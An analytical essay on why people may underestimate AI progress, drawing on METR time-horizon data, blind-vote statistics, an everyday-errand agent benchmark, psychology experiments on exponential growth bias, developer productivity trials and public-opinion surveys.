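OpenAI promoted GPT-5 heavily before its launch in August 2025. According to Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025), reactions on social media were more muted, and many people were confused or angry that OpenAI had removed older models they had grown attached to. Some paying users also complained about tighter usage limits. These complaints were about how OpenAI ran the product, so they are weak evidence of GPT-5's ability.

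The measured distance from GPT-4 was large, but GPT-5's distance from the models just before it was much smaller:

| Compared with | Its time horizon | GPT-5's time horizon | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 3.6 hours | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 minutes | 3.6 hours | 5.2 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.0 hours | 3.6 hours | 0.8 |

These are METR's estimates on TH1.1. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar pattern. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, but more than two thirds of that rise had happened by the time o1 came out in December 2024.

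When GPT-5 came out, people who had been using o3 saw about a seventh of the progress since GPT-4, measured in doublings, because they had already seen the rest. Their disappointment is understandable if they expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

That explanation does not work for most free users. They had rarely tried a reasoning model, so switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could have been a large improvement for them. But METR measured GPT-5 on software tasks with reasoning enabled. Most people were asking ChatGPT easier things, and even after the launch, 93% of free users did not use reasoning on a given day. They may therefore never have encountered most of the improvement, even though they had access to it.

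### Small steps and blind votes

Releases are now so frequent that a new one often differs little from the last. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI's Sol line went through at least three versions: GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026), notes that GPT-6 Sol scored close to GPT-5.6 Sol in an overall model ranking, and that some developers thought it was worse.

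Blind comparisons give a sense of how hard small steps are to notice. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, people see two anonymous answers to the same message and vote for the better one. The site then gives each model a rating like the Elo ratings of chess players. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes is

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in Elo points | Expected share of votes |
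|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A model with a 100-point lead still loses more than a third of the votes. A person would need about 100 blind comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 2,400 to have the same chance of detecting a 20-point lead.

Suppose a company makes ten releases, each rated 20 points higher than the last. Someone who compares each one only with its predecessor will probably never notice an improvement, yet the last model would win 76% of votes against the model from ten releases earlier. Because the ratings rise in a straight line, this failure to notice does not depend on exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage.

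Frequent users may therefore notice this kind of progress less easily than someone who returns after a year away. Anyone can save a few difficult requests and retry them every year to see the total change.

Elo ratings also depend on what voters ask. Suppose voters compare the two models from the first example, always preferring a right answer to a wrong one and otherwise choosing at random. The new model wins 69% of votes on the hard question, a lead of 139 points, and 50.8% on the easy question, a lead of about 5. If nine in ten voters ask the easy question and the rest ask the hard one, the lead is 18 points, even though neither model has changed.

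When two answers are both right, voters may prefer the friendlier or better formatted one, so a company can gain rating points without making its model more capable, and a more capable model can lose points. A small lead in blind votes could reflect a large improvement in ability or an improvement in style.

### Models the public cannot use

The public cannot use some of the strongest models. Axios reported in July 2026 that Anthropic still limited Mythos to a small number of trusted organisations, and that OpenAI had first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected partners. Anthropic's Fable, a less powerful model related to Mythos, was offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June because of US export controls.

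So far, delays of this kind explain less than the other causes. At the recent rate of about 16 ECI points a year, a one-month delay puts public models 1.3 points behind, compared with the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. As with free models, a constant delay doesn't change the slope. But if companies hold back their best models for longer each time, someone who compares only public models will underestimate both the level and the slope.

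### Karpathy's two groups

Karpathy's April 2026 post combines two of these explanations. The first is that many people tried free ChatGPT the year before and still judge AI by what they saw. The second is that even the best paid models have improved most in technical work. He thinks someone who pays $200 a month but uses AI for searches, writing and advice will miss most of the recent gains.

He gives two reasons for this unevenness. One is that programs can check code, while writing is harder to grade. The other is that technical work is worth more to business customers, so AI companies put more of their staff on it. If he is right about the second reason, everyday uses could improve faster by becoming more profitable.

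As a result, Karpathy thinks, two groups talk past each other. One laughs at videos of ChatGPT's voice mode failing at simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The other pays for the best coding agents, uses them professionally, and watches them finish programming that would normally take days. Willison quotes his point that both groups are seeing real behaviour, because the voice mode fails at "the dumbest questions" while Codex can spend an hour reorganising a whole code base.

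This fits the usage data well, but Karpathy based it on what he saw on social media, where people with strong opinions are easiest to find. Using a coding agent may convince people that AI is advancing fast, but people who already believe that are also more likely to pay for one, so it's unclear which causes which. A fair test would give the same agent to randomly chosen people and compare their opinions before and after.

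His account also doesn't imply that the second group is right about AI in general. Programmers who see fast progress in their own field may expect the same in every other field, and people who ask for recipes may underestimate progress by generalizing from their own use in the same way.

### Shumer's essay

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, an investor and former chief executive of an AI start-up, made that wider claim in an essay that spread quickly online. He argued that AI threatened any job done in front of a computer. His main evidence, Eadicicco reports, was his own work. He would describe an app he wanted, and the AI would write tens of thousands of lines of code, test the app, and make decisions that he thought showed taste and judgement. If AI could program that well, he reasoned, it could also begin to improve itself.

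Critics questioned both Shumer's evidence and the conclusion he drew from it. His essay did not say clearly which model he had used or what it had built. He later told CNN that he mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and that the app was a test project of medium to high complexity. In 2024, AI researchers had accused him of exaggerating his own model's performance, and he had apologised. That is a reason to want independent evidence, though by 2026 many other programmers were reporting similar experiences.

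Landay's objection was more important. He thought the essay overstated AI's role even in software, where models still made mistakes and were not writing themselves. He also argued that code has a logical structure that lets a machine test whether it works, which is not true of the work in many jobs. OpenAI's later records partly support this, since its agents' success rate ranged from 25% to 79% depending on the type of task. But the lowest rate was for a kind of programming, so the records don't support a simple divide between code and everything else.

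Eadicicco also cites two studies that sceptics could use against Shumer. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI found that leading models produced flawed work on assignments such as visualising data and coding video games. METR found that developers took 19% longer when they used AI, but its study used tools from early 2025, a year older than those Shumer described, so it is weak evidence about what he could do with GPT-5.3 Codex.

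Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures told CNN that people disagree about AI because their experience of it varies widely. That explains why Shumer's essay seemed obvious to some readers and absurd to others. Murphy has an interest in this explanation, because his firm has invested in Anthropic and the explanation implies that unimpressed people need more exposure to the product.

### When unimpressed users are right

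Many people who say that AI is not very useful to them may be right about their own tasks. ShellBench is relevant because it tests errands instead of mathematics or software engineering. Koc and colleagues grouped more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants that users had agreed to share, and based the tasks on common groups of requests. The typical task comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendar entries, some out of date.

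The best model, GPT-6 Astra, failed 37.5% of its attempts. When it tried each task three times, it passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks and at least one on 75.1%. If failure were equally likely on every task, those figures would be 24% and 95%. Its failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and it failed every attempt on about a quarter of them all. Someone whose errands fall into that quarter will find the agent useless however often they try, while someone else finds it dependable.

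Some of the failures were serious. In a task about freight bills, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3% of attempts across all models. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* adds that in a laptop handover task, agents failed to recognise and hide a confidential access token in 18.6% of attempts. Even when agents got everything else right, they broke at least one safety requirement in about 10% of attempts.

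Other failures would bother users less. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement, and a typical task has seven or eight. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the files they had based the choice on. Naming the files was part of the request, so this was a real omission, but most people would still have found the recommendation useful.

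All-or-nothing grading magnifies differences between models, whereas blind votes shrink them. If a task had 7.5 independent requirements, Astra's score of 62.5% would mean that it met each one 94% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna's 18.8% would mean that it met each one 80% of the time.

The most common safety failure among the 20 tasks intended for public release is also hard to interpret. In 79.5% of attempts at one task, the agent's plan did not ensure that someone would pick up a child from school. An answer that never mentions the pickup counts as the same failure as one that cancels it. Both would matter to a parent, but the first may be more incomplete than dangerous.

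The grading contains errors. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and when people checked a sample of its decisions on single requirements, they agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Since one wrong fail makes the whole attempt count as a failure, the true success rates may be somewhat higher. The test also didn't use ChatGPT's chat window, and UA.News points out that it didn't use the companies' own software for consumer assistants such as Meta's Muse. Users of those products may therefore get better or worse results.

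Results were even worse in an earlier test. Neurohive's *ClawBench* reports that in spring 2026 the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed only 33% of everyday tasks on real websites, such as booking a flight or applying for a job. Agents scored 65–75% on older tests that used copies of websites.

The scores of 33% on ClawBench and 62.5% on ShellBench cannot be compared to show a trend, because the tasks, tools and grading all differ. ShellBench measures performance only in November 2026. On that test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 39.7% of its attempts, against 21.1% for the older DeepSeek V4 Pro. This hints that AI may be improving quickly at errands too, but measuring how quickly would require repeating the same test over several years.

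## Experiments on how people judge growth and their own gains from AI

Chatbot users can miss fast progress because easy requests do not reveal it. Psychologists have found that people also underestimate steady percentage growth, even with the numbers in front of them. This exponential growth bias could help explain the slow early reactions to COVID-19 that Schrittwieser compared with talk of an AI "bubble". But in METR's trial, programmers who worked with AI for many hours overestimated how much it helped them.

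### Extending a series of numbers

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, where each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and asked what the value would be five steps later. The correct answer for this series is about 22,000. Nine in ten participants answered with less than half the correct value.

Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe the error with a formula. In a series y = e^(bx), every step multiplies the value by e^b. The participants' answers fitted a smaller multiplier,

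α × e^(βb)

where β is the share of the exponent that people take into account and α is their general willingness to give large numbers. In the earlier experiments α was 1 or slightly more, and β was typically below 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person multiplies by 1.22 at each step instead of 2.7, and gets from 148 to about 400 instead of 22,000. People who worked out every intermediate value did no better, because they used the same small multiplier each time.

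People can underestimate growth more when they see more data points. Wagenaar and Timmers tested this with 128 psychology students in Leiden, who had 20 seconds for each problem. Some students saw a rise from 3 to 148 as three numbers, some as five and some as seven. For a target where the correct extrapolation was about 8,100, curves fitted to the students' answers imply guesses of about 780 with three numbers, 440 with five and 320 with seven. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same rise is split into more steps. If people judge AI the same way, frequent releases would make its growth look smaller even to someone who wrote down every score.

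People extrapolate falling series much better than rising ones. In Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), about a quarter of participants who saw falling numbers gave the statistically correct continuation.

People may sensibly guess low, because growth in the real world usually levels off. Wagenaar and Timmers tried to rule out this explanation by telling students to assume that the process would continue "uninhibited", but some students may still have relied on what usually happens.

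### Savings and epidemics

That excuse is weaker for savings, because compound interest has no natural ceiling. In the first experiment of *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 7% a year, $1,000 becomes about $15,000 in that time, but someone who expects the same $70 every year will predict only $3,800. A person who makes this mistake will probably also underestimate how fast an unpaid debt grows. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) cites Stango and Zinman's 2009 work on household finance as evidence that the bias affects families' financial decisions.

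People who misjudge exponential growth are often unaware of it. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy, even with a financial incentive to be accurate. A calculator would not help someone who misunderstands how the growth works, because it would correct only their arithmetic.

Lammers and colleagues ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US coronavirus cases were rising very fast. They first asked participants to estimate the total number of cases on each of the past five days. On average, participants underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they did not consistently underestimate the number of cases. Because the question was about the past, expecting growth to slow down soon could not justify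 underestimating it.

Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues link this to President Trump's early statements playing down the virus, although they did not test what caused the difference.

In the next study, a randomly chosen group read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine them rising by the same number each day. The warning partly corrected their estimates of past cases and made them more supportive of social distancing. It combined a lesson about growth with the actual doubling time, so the result does not show which of the two helped.

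In the last study, all participants knew the current number of cases and the doubling time, and had to predict the number 15 days later. One group first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who made only the final estimate, and they supported social distancing more. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports that a similar teaching method reduced the bias in Germany.

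Intermediate steps had not helped in the Dutch experiments. A likely reason is that the Dutch participants had to work out the multiplier themselves, whereas the Americans knew it and each of their steps covered exactly one doubling. Lammers and colleagues suggest another reason, that people learn more readily about a threat to their own lives. The method helps people extend a doubling correctly, but not judge whether it will continue.

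The way researchers describe growth also affects how people judge it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group read how much a disease grew each day, and another read how long it took to double. The table gives their median answers.

| Question | Told the daily growth | Told the doubling time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with slow spread (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | 5,000 | 15,000 | about 13,000 |
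| Cases with fast spread (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | 15,000 | 256,000 | about 1 million |
| Effect of slowing the fast spread to the slow one | 8,600 | 82,000 | about 985,000 |

On the question about fast spread, 90% of people who knew the daily growth showed the bias, compared with 67% of those who knew the doubling time. METR therefore probably helps its readers by reporting doubling times. But even among people who knew the doubling time, the median answer to the last question was less than a tenth of the correct one. People who understand that something is growing fast may still have little sense of how much a change in its growth rate would matter.

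### Reading a log scale

The log scale of most AI charts probably makes a trend easier to extend, since readers only have to continue a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They varied the shape of the trend, the vertical scale, the amount of noise, and whether people pointed to the answer or gave a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias but underestimated noisy exponential growth.

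*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* compared linear and log scales using charts of an epidemic. Each of 122 participants saw 20 charts and estimated a future value. They underestimated growth most when the chart had a linear scale and showed a later stage of the epidemic. Their estimates were more accurate on a log scale.

A person can extend the line on a log chart correctly and still misread the value it reaches. Suppose the line shows time horizons, rises one centimetre for each doubling, and has reached 40 hours. Three centimetres higher is 320 hours. Someone who sees that the last centimetre added 20 hours, and assumes each of the next three will too, will read that point as 100 hours.

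According to Iowa State University's *BBC discusses Bhattacharya paper*, the economist Joydeep Bhattacharya and his co-authors speculated, without testing the idea, that log charts in the media were counterproductive during the pandemic because they made exponential growth look more linear than it was. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* tested linear and log scales with participants from the humanities and the formal sciences, and found that either scale can strongly affect people's interpretation if it does not suit the context.

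A log chart is therefore probably good for showing when a trend will reach a certain level but poor for showing how large the change will be. Forecasters can make the size of the change clearer by writing the actual values, such as 40 hours and 320 hours, beside the line.

### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

People can misjudge what AI is doing for them now, as well as future growth. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial of this. The 16 developers in the trial worked on large public software projects and had an average of five years' experience with their own project. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

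Before starting a task, each developer predicted how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. If so, they could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in the first half of 2025. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task had taken.

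The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected to save 24%, and after the trial they still believed that they had saved 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the numbers are:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
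| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers were not generally bad at judging time, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). The measured result also came from times they reported themselves. They seem to have gone wrong mainly in comparing how long a task took with how long it would have taken without AI, which they never observed.

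The screen recordings show how developers may have lost time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. However, Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were giving up speed to make their work easier.

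The slowdown does not apply to programmers in general. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were old, averaged over a million lines of code and demanded very high quality. Becker and colleagues think AI could greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial better supports the narrower conclusion that people can use a tool for hours and still misjudge how much time it saves.

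People who know AI well can overrate its practical value. The 54 machine-learning experts had detailed information about the trial and a financial incentive to be accurate, but their estimates were further off than the developers'.

### Why METR changed its method

METR started another trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that, with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

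METR thinks these numbers probably understate the true benefit, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. One developer compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI.

A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI shortens 70% of them by 4% and the other 30% by half. The real saving is about 18% of the total time. If the developer submits only tasks from the first group, the trial will find a saving of 4%.

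Several other factors made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, so they could not say clearly how long each had taken.

METR called the data very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up. It sounded more confident in its *Progress Report* (2026), which said the data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts METR's overall estimate at a speed-up of about 6%. The analysis reaches 20% under assumptions its author chose to favour high speed-ups, and the author offers neither number as a best guess.

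The new results make it much less likely that AI still slows down experienced programmers, but they do not show that programmers have become better at judging how much it helps them. Some developers report very large gains, but METR warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

METR nevertheless also uses surveys, because they are cheap and can cover questions that a trial cannot. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased people's speed and how much it had increased the value of what they produced. These gains can differ if AI changes what people choose to do. A programmer may build a small tool in one hour instead of ten, but if the tool was not worth ten hours of work, the gain in value is far less than tenfold.

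METR has also considered giving developers a fixed set of tasks, which would stop them from holding any back, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Another option is to assign each person to work entirely with or without AI, which would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the trial, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### From growth bias to opinions about AI

The growth experiments used number series, savings and epidemics, and METR's trials measured working time. None of them tested how people extend a trend in AI capabilities. That exponential growth bias makes the public underestimate AI progress is therefore a plausible inference, which these studies did not test directly.

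The idea that people underestimate AI progress because they misjudge exponential growth assumes that they have seen the data. Participants in the growth experiments were usually shown the numbers, and Americans in March 2020 heard about coronavirus cases constantly. People who have never seen a series of AI results may underestimate progress because they lack information. In that case, a list of recent scores would help them more than a lesson about doubling.

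To test whether people underestimate AI progress because they lack information or because of growth bias, researchers could show one group METR's time horizons up to a certain date, show another group nothing, and ask both to estimate the horizon a year later. If only the group without data guessed too low, lack of information would be the better explanation. If both groups did, growth bias would become more likely, though some people might guess low because they expected the trend to slow.

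The inference also depends on AI growing exponentially in something people care about. Time horizons have grown exponentially, but the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in roughly a straight line, and there is no agreed scale of capability for deciding which describes progress better. Ciccione and colleagues found little bias in how people extend linear trends. A person who thinks of progress as steady gains in the quality of answers may therefore predict those gains well but still be surprised when AI completes a task that takes a person a month.

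The same person can have both growth bias and the developers' overconfidence. Participants in Lammers and colleagues' study overestimated the early case numbers and underestimated the later ones. Similarly, a programmer could believe that AI saves 20% of their time when it saves none, and also underestimate how capable models will be two years later.

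## What surveys show about public beliefs

Surveys can help show whether people underestimate AI progress, as they underestimate the growth of savings and epidemics. Most polls ask how people feel about AI, which is poor evidence of what they know. A few ask for forecasts, and in these the public usually expects slower progress than experts do. But when both groups forecast METR's time horizon for the end of 2026, their answers were almost the same, and both were too low.

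### The same forecast from experts and the public

The most direct comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon (the length of task that a model completes four times in five) that any model would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Respondents also forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more.

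The table gives each group's median answers. The doubling times are calculated from those answers, counting to the end of the year named.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Implied doubling time during 2026 | 6.9 months | 7.1 months | 8.4 months |
| Year of 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
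| Implied doubling time after 2026 | 20 months | 39 months | 93 months |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts' median.

The experts' median was 24 minutes longer than the public's, a difference of about three weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The error that both groups shared was much larger. METR had estimated in January that the horizon was doubling every 131 days, and at that rate the record would have gone from 1.5 hours to about 5.8 hours by the end of December. The experts' answer fits a doubling every seven months, the rate METR had published a year earlier, so some of them may have been using the old number.

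The true figure is probably higher still. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on the suite that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, and if the same ratio holds for Astra, its 80% horizon is nearly 8 hours. If this rough guess is about right, AI's 80% horizon nearly reached eight hours in 2026, roughly two years before the superforecasters' median date, four years before the experts' and eleven years before the public's.

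The groups differed far more on the eight-hour question than on the 2026 question. All of them expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, and the public expected it to almost stop, with only one doubling in nearly eight years. Perhaps people did not connect the two questions. Anyone who knew that the record stood at 1.5 hours could guess that it would double by December. But eight hours of expert work sounds like a full workday, and some people may have answered by asking when AI would replace a colleague. The two medians also may not describe any one person's view, since the median respondent can be a different person on each question.

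The panel's public group began with about 1,400 people, most of them unusually engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but they are not a random sample of Americans. People who never join such studies may follow AI less closely, so the real gap between experts and the public could be wider.

### How much the two groups overlap

Stanford HAI's *AI Index* compares experts with the public on 68 forecasts from the panel's earlier surveys, which covered many more subjects. On forecasts about AI's capabilities, the two groups agreed in 9% of cases. When they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time, or in about 65% of all cases.

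Experts predicted a 2030 score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath that was 25 points higher than the public's prediction. Since scores can't exceed 100%, the public's median forecast was at most 75%. GPT-6 Astra has already come close to the maximum on the hardest tier, so the public's forecast was almost certainly too low, and the experts' may have been too.

Experts and the public also differ on how much people will use AI. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%. (The summary at the front of the *AI Index* chapter gives the experts' figure as 80%, which seems to be a misprint, since the chapter's text gives 18% and a gap of 8.2 points between the two groups.) These forecasts depend on employers and habits as well as on what models can do, so a low forecast doesn't necessarily mean that someone underrates the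 technology.

In a few cases the public expected more than the experts did. The public gave AI a higher chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, and expected AI to use more electricity. Both subjects get a lot of press coverage, which might explain why people who expect slow progress in general expected more in these cases.

The two groups' forecasts also overlap considerably, which the medians don't show, so being an AI expert only weakly predicts whether someone expects faster progress than a member of the public. Stanford HAI reports that in direct comparisons experts were 16% more likely than the public to predict faster progress. This means that in a randomly chosen pair of one expert and one member of the public, the expert would give the faster forecast about 54% of the time, or 58% if the 16% is a difference in percentage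 points.

Experts also disagree a great deal with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. It also reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies have warned about. Someone who trusts those leaders would say that most experts lag behind too. Company leaders have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, but the experts' forecasts have recently been too low on time horizons and on a programming test. The experts' median forecasts are therefore a doubtful standard for judging the public.

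### What people think chatbots do

A pollster could test whether people underrate what AI can do now by listing tasks, asking which ones the best models can complete, and scoring the answers. The large polls mostly ask about other things, such as how chatbots work.

Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research carried out in August 2025. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Far fewer knew how. Asked what a chatbot does when it gets a question, they answered:

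| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passes the question to a person, who writes the answer | 6% |

Mishra counts the answer about guessing words as correct. Among regular users, 27% chose that answer and 44% chose the database. They did no better than everyone else, so using a chatbot does not seem to teach people how it works.

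About half of respondents (51%) knew that chatbots can make things up. Non-users did slightly better on this question than users, by 52% to 49%. Mishra finds this surprising, but the difference could easily be chance, because the survey's margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample and larger for any subgroup.

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database may overrate it in some ways and underrate it in others. They would trust its facts too much, as Mishra worries, because a database does not invent entries. They would also be surprised to see it write a new program or prove a new theorem, because no database would already contain one. Respondents in this survey did not have to predict what a chatbot could do, so this is only an inference.

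The mistaken belief that chatbots look up their answers is understandable, because many do search the web before they reply. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 60% of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results and 42% use chatbots to look for information. Knowing that a model predicts words also tells people little about what it can do. Some may conclude that it cannot reason, while others expect it to do a scientist's job.

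Pew has also asked Americans whether people make too much of AI. In a September 2025 interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam said that 36% of the public thought people were making AI a smaller deal than it really is, 36% thought people described it about right, and 21% thought people made too much of it. Most Americans therefore did not dismiss AI as hype. However, respondents were comparing AI with what they hear about it, so someone who hears very little could call AI underrated and still have a modest idea of what it can do.

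### Finding AI too fast while underrating it

In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow.

People can say that AI is developing too fast and still underestimate how fast it is improving, because "too fast" compares the pace they perceive with the pace they would like. Suppose a woman believes that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every two years, and thinks society could cope with a doubling every five. She will tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast. She would give the same answer if she learned that the length doubles in less than four months, even though her estimate had been wrong by a factor of more than six.

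People can also see fast progress and not mind it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI was bound to keep progressing fast, and that "the speed doesn't really bother me". No one could tell from her answer to the poll's question whether she had noticed the progress.

Public support for slowing AI down has changed little as AI has become more capable. In August 2023, a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The best model then had a time horizon of a few minutes. Three years later it was about a working week, and the share of people who wanted slower progress was much the same. The survey questions were different, so a small change could have gone unnoticed,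 but one would expect a large change if people were reacting closely to what AI could do.

The wording of the question matters too. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found in February 2026 that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost exactly the Associated Press's figure. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, and excluding them raises the share to 75%, so the two polls agree less closely than they appear to.

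Politics also affects the answers. In a poll from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the Associated Press poll in September, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. By then President Trump was opposing calls to slow AI down. The polls come from different organisations, so the gap may have grown less than it seems. Still, Republicans' answers more likely changed because they wanted something different than because they had received different news about what models could do.

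Asking people whether AI is developing faster than they expected comes much closer to testing the claim about pace. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that a slight majority of Americans said in March that it was. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the share at 51%, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. So about half of the public says it underestimated AI progress. Few people had written down an expectation, and some may have agreed because people around them say AI is moving fast. But the answers fit the forecasting panel's results, where most experts could also have said that time horizons grew faster than they had expected.

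### Optimism and knowledge

The best-known difference between experts and the public is that experts are more optimistic about AI. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. It defined experts as people in the United States whose work or research related to AI and who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Stanford HAI reports that 84% of the experts and 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. For the economy, the shares were 69% and 21%. Few in either group expected a positive effect on elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

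Two people can agree about what AI will be able to do and disagree about who will gain from it, so these gaps don't show that the public knows less. The experts chose a well-paid field, often because they believed in it. A cashier who correctly expects a machine to take over her job has less to look forward to.

The public is pessimistic about jobs because it expects AI to have a large effect. Among the adults, 64% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. If expected job losses measured how powerful people think AI is, the public would rate AI as more powerful than the experts do, although it expects slower progress on most of the panel's questions. The pattern varies by occupation. For truck drivers, 62% of experts but only 33% of the public expected fewer jobs, perhaps because the experts knew more about self-driving vehicles.

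Age differences also suggest that using AI does not make people like it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, about twice the share of older adults. But 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

The superforecasters are a possible counterexample. They do not generally work in AI, but in the spring 2026 survey 69.8% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. They also expected AI to master eight-hour tasks sooner than either of the other groups did. Studying the evidence may make people more hopeful, or people who become superforecasters may already be hopeful about technology. A survey taken at one time is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

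The size of the optimism gap also depends on how the question is asked. In Pew's 2026 survey, 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 42% of the panel's public group expected a positive effect on the country. Pew let people answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, and 31% did; another 13% were unsure. These two results for the public differ by 26 points, more than the 15.5-point gap between the public and the experts on the panel.

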